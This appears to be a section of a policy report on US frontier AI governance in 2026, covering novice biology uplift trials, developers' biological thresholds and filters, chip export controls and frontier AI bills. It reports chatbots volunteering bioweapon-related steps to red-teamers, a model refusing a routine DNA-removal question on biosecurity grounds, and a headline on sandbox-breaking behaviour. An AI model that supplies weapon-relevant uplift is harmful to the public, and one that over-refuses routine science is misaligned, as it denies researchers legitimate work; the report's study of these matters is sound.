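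In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model as an attacker would and judge its answers. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman said that a chatbot volunteered steps in a hypothetical attack that he "hadn't thought to ask", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). AI companies reply that such answers reflect public information. Red-teaming can reveal dangers that a fixed list of questions misses, but novices often lack an expert's ability to tell a good answer from a bad one.

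A controlled trial measures uplift most directly. Researchers randomly assign people to use the internet with or without AI, then compare how many in each group complete the same tasks.

### The trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial in a physical laboratory ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They gave 77 access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

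Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that modeled how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The core series of tasks consisted of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that researchers commonly use in gene therapy. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

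Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group and 55.3 percent of the internet group succeeded, but even this gap narrowly missed statistical significance.

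Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 out of 100 novices would complete such a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that about 14 would with AI, with a plausible range of about 7 to 26.

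The trial suggests that mid-2025 models did not give novices a very large advantage in the laboratory, but it does not rule out a smaller one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

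### Why the result does not carry over to 2026 models

The newest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and participants got Opus 4.1 only four days before it ended. Developers have since released several generations of models.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of participants' chats and notebooks, suggests that this matters a great deal. Many people had attributed the low success rates to tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that comes only with practice. But the DNA assembly task, which the paper examined, begins with a choice that requires no manual skill. Participants had to pick the right fragments from a bank of 17 and a suitable method for joining them.

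In the original trial, 56 people in the AI group were counted as requesting the correct fragments. Many of them had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve made the right DNA, so the success rate in the hands-on part was as high as 12 out of 29, or 41 percent. Counting all 56 had put the rate at 21 percent, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

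The 41 percent may overstate how well novices in general would do, because those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the models' bad advice explains part of the result, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. This is a reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, though novices may still fail to follow better advice successfully.

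People with basic university training in biology may be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that they may gain more from AI because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

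Newer trials have not settled the matter. In February 2026 Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues reported that, on computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A critique, *Novice Uplift?*, noted that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 17 percent, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a smaller trial of how much AI models helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. It compared Beam, which was then unreleased, with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The trial covered one pathogen, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. It also measured only the danger Beam would add to what Kimi K3 already poses, so it would show no difference if both models were equally dangerous.

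No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, wrote that the 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year and that the main barrier to running more is a shortage of skilled people, not cost. Companies now release models much faster than researchers can test them this way, so companies have to set safeguards before they have good evidence.

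### The developers' biological thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish known weapons from new ones. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, while CB-2 covers help with new ones. OpenAI's "High" level resembles CB-1. Its "Critical" level covers models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or that could make a biological threat without human help.

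In 2025, both companies strengthened their safeguards against the lower danger when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High since that July. It rated GPT-5 High despite having no definitive evidence that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm, and it gave GPT-5.6 the same rating, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*. Outside tests suggest the caution was reasonable. SecureBio found that an unreleased OpenAI model outscored every human expert who had taken its virology test.

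In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for the higher danger. Yet it also concluded that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The judgment therefore depends heavily on how Anthropic words the threshold. Anthropic has since changed that wording, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its policy.

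The thresholds trigger safeguards that users notice. Classifiers in Anthropic's Fable models block most biology research requests, and a less capable model, Opus 5, answers them instead. Organizations can apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program for access to Mythos, which has looser restrictions, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also vet users who want access to advanced capabilities and monitor accounts.

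Anthropic has since made its filters less strict. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology. In November, Fable 5.2 had about 40 percent fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust, but this is its own assessment.

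False alarms are a real drawback of biosecurity safeguards. In September a researcher asked several models how a chemical treatment removes human DNA from patient samples, a routine question in diagnosing infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four open-weight models answered, two of them better than Anthropic's older Opus 5, according to bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). One harmless question is weak evidence of how open-weight models handle dangerous ones. But the Commerce Department's center also found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than its American rivals, so a determined user whom Claude refuses may simply turn to another model.

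A good filter must distinguish between users as well as questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test with questions a model should refuse for everyone, questions it should answer only for verified researchers, and harmless questions it should always answer. A company that measures only refusals could get a perfect score with a model that is useless to biologists.

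Developers can also fail to keep their filters switched on. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that its biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded its February assessment, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders could hardly have found this serious lapse on their own.

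AI companies have kept their biological safeguards even though no federal law requires them and the companies lose customers and goodwill by doing so. This is some of the clearest evidence that safety frameworks change what developers do.

### What the federal government still does

In the 2025 Action Plan, the White House told the Commerce Department's center to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including biological ones, and to keep its tests up to date with help from security agencies. The center kept this part of its mandate when it was renamed in 2025.

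The center's published biology test does not grade the accuracy of a model's answers, but a newer chemistry test, DualChem, deals with that problem. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, built DualChem in partnership with the center and published it in autumn 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The test has 600 questions on chemistry that people could use for good or harm.

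Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. These results are useful evidence about safeguards, but they concern chemistry, and the center has published nothing comparable on the accuracy of biological help.

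The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, told The Irish Times that he expected a "Mythos moment" in biology, perhaps within a year. The government wrote the order after the Mythos model had caused alarm, and it could respond just as late in biology.

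Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology to study the field and has acted on some of its advice, mainly on supply chains. The BIOSECURE Act follows the commission's recommendation to keep risky Chinese suppliers out of government-related work. Neither that act nor S. 3741, the pending screening bill that drew partly on the commission's work, would require developers to test AI models.

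### Design tools and biological data

Unlike chatbots, which mostly produce text and code, biological design tools are specialized models that produce DNA or protein sequences. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two of these tools, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete virus genomes, 16 of which yielded working viruses that killed *E. coli* bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, but the experiment showed that AI can design a complete, working genome.

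The expertise needed to use such tools has offered some protection, but AI agents may weaken it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that several frontier developers founded, warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents may increasingly coordinate several tools through a whole project, from planning an experiment to running laboratory equipment. Testing the chatbot or the design tool alone would miss what they can do together. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

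Federal oversight of biological design tools has shrunk since 2024. Executive Order 14110 set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but that threshold lapsed with the rest of the reporting duty, and nothing has replaced it. The state transparency laws cover only general-purpose models. Even the old threshold might have missed some dangerous tools, because a fairly small model trained on the right data can be very capable in biology.

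That is the main argument for controlling the data instead. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats biological data as a separate area of prevention, alongside general-purpose models, design tools and DNA orders. Data controls would apply to a small share of biological data, such as measurements of which genetic changes help a virus spread or escape immunity. Vetted researchers could use this data in secure systems, but developers would not train public models on it.

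Keeping hazardous biological data out of AI training could work better than a filter, since users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight tool but cannot easily add knowledge that was left out of its training. But it would do little about data already public, and a developer abroad might ignore the rule. Vaccine researchers also need some of the same data. No federal law appears to impose such controls on AI training, and the Action Plan mostly pushes toward more data, including a possible program to sequence the genomes of life on federal land.

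### Bipartisan attention and federal capacity

Biosecurity survived the turn to competitiveness largely because both parties see it as a national security issue. The Senate's screening bill has sponsors from both parties, and the Commerce center kept its biological work when it lost other subjects. An official can support testing AI models for biological weapons risks without endorsing the broader AI regulation that the administration opposes.

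The agreement does not depend on firm evidence about AI. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explained that successful biological attacks are extremely rare and that people who want to commit one seldom have the skills. The people most worried about AI fear it will supply those skills, while skeptics point out how much else an attacker needs. Both groups can support more testing, which may be why testing has attracted less opposition than limits on models.

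But attention has not produced much capacity. SFist reported that by April 2026 the administration had scaled back some biodefense funding and key federal posts were empty. Steph Guerra, who expanded the federal government's capacity to test models for national security risks while at NIST, now works at the research organization RAND, according to its *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026).

The British government, by contrast, has committed £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have promised up to £200 million more. The American center has about $10 million a year from Congress to cover biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and foreign models. The comparison is not exact, because the British lab will also use AI to develop medicines and vaccines.

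SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes that the government require an independent biological evaluation of every model it buys or uses. It also proposes some protection from lawsuits for developers that submit to testing and fix the problems it reveals. The purchasing rule would reach most large developers because they want government contracts. Private evaluators could do much of the testing, but the government would still need enough biologists on staff to tell a rigorous evaluation from a superficial one.

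## Export controls on AI chips

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialized chips, and American companies, especially Nvidia, design the best of them. Since October 2022, the United States has used export law to keep the most powerful chips out of China. These controls have more legal force than most frontier safety measures. They bind the companies that sell and handle the hardware, and violations can lead to heavy fines or prison.

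The idea of controlling chips survived the turn to competitiveness because officials had long defended it as a way to stay ahead of China. But the turn split officials between those who want to withhold the chips and those who want to sell enough of them to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Since 2025, policy has moved back and forth between the two approaches.

### How the controls work

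The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H20 performs about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and its H200 performs about 990 trillion.

- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368
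- H200: 990 × 16 = 15,840

A second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimeters. It prevents companies from avoiding the limits by splitting one powerful processor into several small ones. A chip is controlled if its TPP is at least 4,800, if its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density is at least 1.6, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 3.2.

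The H20 narrowly avoids all three limits. *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*, published by Tom's Hardware, lists its TPP as 2,368 and its density as 2.9. BIS had tightened its limits in October 2023 because Chinese developers were training models with little trouble on the H800, an earlier Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. Nvidia then deliberately cut its designs down to fit the new limits, as Tom's Hardware explained.

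The H200 uses a processor of the same size as the H20's, so its density is about 19. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that opposes the sales, puts the H200 at almost ten times the threshold, based on the lowest limit, 1,600. The H200 is a little over three times the limit of 4,800, which applies at any density.

TPP leaves out the speed of a chip's memory, which matters a lot for inference (running a finished model). The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware and *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*.

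| Chip | TPP | Share of the H200's TPP | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,840 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Huawei 910C | 12,032 | 76% | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 15% | 4.0 |

The H20 has much lower total processing performance (TPP) than Huawei's 910C but faster memory. It is about 20 percent faster at inference than the H100, an Nvidia chip that BIS had barred from China, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* argued that this was a serious gap in the controls, since developers now also use inference to train models and make them more capable.

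A company that wants to export a controlled chip must apply to BIS for a license. BIS refuses nearly every application under a review policy of "presumption of denial", but may approve or refuse one under "case-by-case" review. The controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so Nvidia cannot avoid them by shipping from Taiwan.

BIS can also put a particular company on its Entity List. American suppliers then need a license to send that company goods, software or technology covered by the export rules, and BIS usually denies it. The list dates from 1997, when the government used it to flag organizations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programs, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

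Two gaps have weakened this system. Smugglers can buy chips through a company in a third country and send them on to China. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent computing power from foreign data centers, apparently without breaking any rule. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) pointed out that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips after the controls on China tightened. Import figures alone cannot show how many of those chips went to local customers, were rented to Chinese companies or were sent on to China.

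### From the diffusion rule to the H200

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to close these gaps with the AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025. The rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country group, and controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, using a threshold of 10^26 training operations.

Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026. The older controls on China stayed in force, but the control on model weights, the part of the rule closest to frontier safety, did not survive. A rule that made companies guard their weights would have reduced the danger of theft by anyone.

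The administration reversed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip more quickly. In April 2025 it told the company that it needed a license to sell the chip to China, which halted shipments. In July it agreed to let sales resume.

The larger change came on December 8, 2025, when Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security carried out the decision on January 15, 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second. More powerful chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, still faced a presumption of denial.

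An exporter has to meet several conditions to get the easier review:

- Shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of the amount sold for use in the United States.
- The sales may not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- The buyer must check its own customers and keep unauthorized companies from using the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm what the chips can do.

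The first two conditions protect American supply, and the others guard against diversion and understated performance. Separate rules still forbid sales for military use. But no condition concerns the safety of the models a Chinese buyer trains. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the policy on commercial grounds, saying it would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

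BIS used its new discretion to approve nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, according to licensing records that Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, released on November 19, 2026. Lau and colleagues reported that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

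If all 880,000 chips were H200s, their combined total processing performance (TPP) would be about 14 billion. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. If each one matched the 910C, their combined TPP would be half that.

But none of the approved chips had shipped by May 11. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China, so some may have shipped between then and the halt. The approvals are good evidence of how far policy had loosened, but not of how much computing power China gained.

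### The tightening of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to restrict the remote rental of AI chips, and it took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to computing power for companies based in Macau and in other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

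"Large" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, whether in one data center or in several that share their work. That is about 758 H200s, each with a TPP of 15,840. At full capacity, that many chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The clusters that companies had to report under Executive Order 14110 were more than 100 times as powerful. A Chinese developer therefore cannot train a frontier model within the new limit, but it could rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centers, which may be enough to run a finished model.

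The rule also applies to chips already abroad. A data center that takes on Chinese customers above the limit needs a license even if it bought its hardware years ago for another purpose. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they may lose access to additional chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how data centers check their customers. If a data center refuses to provide enough information, that is a warning sign the exporter must resolve before selling.

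BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see on shopping sites and social media. The exemption could be hard to enforce, because the same chips can run these systems one day and train a language model the next. The rule also calls for case-by-case review of license applications, so the administration can still approve large rentals.

Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too, unless the buyer belongs to an American company that meets reporting requirements. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the United Arab Emirates also faces a new license requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies.

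The legal basis can be challenged on the same ground as Commerce's June order against Anthropic's models, because BIS used to advise that remote use was not an export. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently assuming that it needed legislation to do so.

BIS now claims that its 2023 rules already barred such rentals, so companies that relied on its earlier advice could be liable for past deals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's assertions about earlier deals "contestable". Data centers have more reason to challenge the rule in court the more BIS relies on this claim.

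A scandal partly explains the rule's timing. It made leaving gaps in the chip controls politically harder for the administration, though it does not bear on whether the controls work.

The Bureau of Industry and Security disclosed in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale took this unusual disclosure as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

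### Megaspeed and the Entity List

On November 23 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Five of the six are Megaspeed's parent company and its affiliates in Malaysia and Thailand. The sixth, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba and buys computing capacity for it in Southeast Asia, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

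The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reported that BIS cited a significant risk of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips. BIS did not claim to have proved smuggling. Under this low standard, the government can act on suspicion without waiting for a criminal case, which should make the list a quick tool.

The government was slow to act against Megaspeed. The investigation began in 2024, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, about 17 months before the US blacklisted it. According to a New York Times account cited by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had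 followed proper procedure.

From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, making it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The listing can cut off new chips and spare parts, but it does not recover the hardware already imported. Investigators in Singapore and the United States are still trying to determine whether any of that hardware went to China.

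### The chip bills in the defense authorization act

Congress may soon write some of these controls into law. Lawmakers want to attach several bills to the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 because Congress has passed a defense act every year for decades. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include three of them, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

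- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad, so that it can detect diversion.
- The MATCH Act would limit sales of chipmaking tools by companies such as ASML of the Netherlands. US officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply American controls to their companies. A late change would let those companies service restricted machines in China with US permission, instead of banning the work outright.

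A fourth bill, the BLADE Act, was also circulating in November, but Eastland did not list it among the bills that got final approval. Eastland reported that the OVERWATCH ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues described an updated version as permanent. The final text was not public by December 4, and both chambers still had to pass the defense act.

As Eastland describes it, the OVERWATCH ban starts one generation above the H200, so it would not reverse the December 2025 decision. Trump already opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the bill would mainly stop him from changing his mind. That has some value after the reversals on the H20 and H200. The bill's language on renting would also give the November rule a firmer legal basis.

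A similar push failed a year earlier, when Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied Congress to remove the GAIN AI Act from the previous defense act. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. This time Nvidia was in a weaker position, and on November 30 it announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to run software that can track where its chips are. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and perhaps infeasible. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking cannot work at all, though it does not prove that tracking will catch smugglers, who may tamper with the software.

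### Do chip controls make AI safer?

BIS justified the November rule by warning that foreign governments could use advanced models to develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. Developers' safety frameworks also cover two of these dangers, weapons and cyberattacks. But BIS's examples do not include loss of control, and the export controls do not require American developers to test models or add safeguards.

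The controls could still make AI safer indirectly, by slowing China down. Computing power is a good target for restrictions because training a frontier model takes many chips, which few factories can make. If Chinese developers fall further behind, American developers can spend more time on testing without losing the lead. But supporters in government seldom make this argument. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

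A lead over China helps safety only if American companies use it to be careful, and they also compete with one another. Anthropic's promise to delay when it clearly leads also depends on its lead over OpenAI and Google. Chip controls do not ease that competition, because both companies can buy all the American chips they can afford. The 2026 pauses of known length lasted two to six weeks. Federal testers estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by several months, so a narrow lead over China probably does not explain why the pauses were so short.

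Opponents argue that the controls speed up China's progress in the long run. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former member of Congress, compares them with a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts, and American companies lost business. He sees the same pattern in Huawei's AI chip shipments in China, which rose from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026.

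Huawei's growth fits his argument, since a Chinese company that cannot get Nvidia's best chips has to buy something else. But China's government was pushing for self-sufficiency in chips well before 2022 and would probably have supported Huawei anyway. Huawei's chips are also worse than Nvidia's, which shipment counts don't show. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Huawei's 910C comes fairly close to Nvidia's H200 on TPP, but Nvidia has since released two more generations of chips.

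The controls may also intensify the race in a way that shipment figures don't measure. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States wants to hold their country back, they have a reason to develop AI faster and to distrust any proposal for shared limits. This is plausible but hard to test. The two governments have held talks on AI despite the controls, though promising to win the race makes it harder for American officials to ask for restraint.

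The performance of Chinese models is the best available check on both arguments. Commerce's testing center estimated that DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 were only four to eight months behind American models. Chinese developers got that close despite more than three years of controls, using some mix of domestic chips, weaker American ones, rented computing and perhaps smuggled hardware. The gap might have been even smaller without the controls, so they have not necessarily failed, but they have not kept dangerous capabilities out of Chinese models that anyone can download.

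The chip controls are a national security measure that may also benefit AI safety. They count as narrowed because BIS now considers license applications for chip exports to China that it would almost certainly have refused at the end of 2024. The November rule partly offset this change by restricting rentals, but the administration wrote it without Congress and can loosen it the same way.

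## Frontier AI bills in Congress written as national security

A federal law would be harder to reverse than a rule the administration wrote by itself. Since late 2024, members of Congress from both parties have proposed several bills on frontier models, mostly presenting them as national security measures. None of the four main bills had become law by early December 2026.

### From "safety" to "security"

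The shift from "safety" to "security" is clearest in the titles of the offices the bills would create. In December 2024, five senators led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office" in the Commerce Department, under an "Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety". The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would create an "Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security".

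Bills to write Commerce's testing center into law changed in the same way. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), from Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, would have established the center under its original name, the "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute". The U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would call it the "Center for AI Security and Innovation". A line at the end of the House bill's June 16 draft still has "Standards" instead of "Security", so the drafters apparently settled on the new name late.

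The security argument is older than Trump's return to office. Romney and his colleagues called their bill the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Sen. Maggie Hassan's office said in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* that the bill dealt "exclusively" with protecting national security against extreme risks. The senators also wrote into the bill that American companies should keep an advantage over foreign adversaries.

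Use of the word "safety" declined, but the range of dangers covered did not. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) is limited to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and would have forbidden the new office to require tests for anything else. It therefore excluded loss of control, which Executive Order 14110 had named a year earlier, but the FRONTIER Act includes that risk.

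| Bill | Hazards named | Agency in charge | Mandatory or voluntary | Penalty | Fate by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, cyber | New AI Safety Review Office in Commerce | Mandatory | Ban on release; Section 9 covers penalties | Expired in January 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | National security, public safety, civil liberties, labor markets | Energy Department | Mandatory | At least $1 million a day | In a Senate committee |
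| AI Security and Innovation Act (June 2026) | National and economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Commerce's testing center | Voluntary | None | Cleared a House committee; not law |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; attacks and crimes by unsupervised models; loss of control | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Mandatory | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million and prison for defying an emergency order | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |

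### Two early attempts at mandatory testing

Under the Romney bill, a developer would have tested its model before release with an evaluation designed by the new office. The office would have compared the danger with a baseline of what a person could do without the model, as biosecurity researchers do when they measure uplift. The office could then have taken up to 90 days to review the results, and could have blocked a release, including an open-weight one, if the developer had not done enough about the risks. The developer could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce.

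The bill covered models above 10^26 training operations, whether general-purpose or specialized in a field such as biology. That threshold would have missed most biological design tools, for which Executive Order 14110 had set a threshold a thousand times lower. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, still called it the first federal bill to provide "robust oversight of frontier AI systems" in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*. Romney introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended and he retired.

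Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the next bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, on September 29, 2025, the day Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The Energy Department would have 90 days after enactment to set up a testing program, and companies that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, model weights and training data if the department asked for them, according to Policy Soup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) adds that developers would have to submit information about a new model before deploying it.

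The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) fits the security label least of the four bills, because it lists risks to civil liberties and "healthy labor and other markets" alongside national security. Sen. Josh Hawley argued that the risks of Big Tech's models "continue to grow unchecked and underreported", according to his office.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), from a blog on industrial security, argued against the bill. It noted that the bill gives the Energy Department no formal power to regulate developers, but argued that requiring them to hand over information or face fines was a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into an active one. That prediction is plausible, because the bill also requires the department to send Congress a detailed federal oversight plan every year. The bill provides no new money, so the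 department would have to pay for the testing program out of its existing budget.

### Two texts and three tiers

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, and invited comments. They then turned parts of it into separate bills. Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, which covers the Commerce center, on June 18, and the FRONTIER Act followed on July 23. Accounts of the FRONTIER Act sometimes confuse it with the earlier discussion draft. For example, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the FRONTIER Act to June.

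The July bill differs from the draft in more than its preemption clause. In June the sponsors wanted the Commerce center to certify outside auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The July bill gives that job to the new Under Secretary and does not mention the center. Trahan's office also promised federal whistleblower standards in June, but the July bill has no section on whistleblowers.

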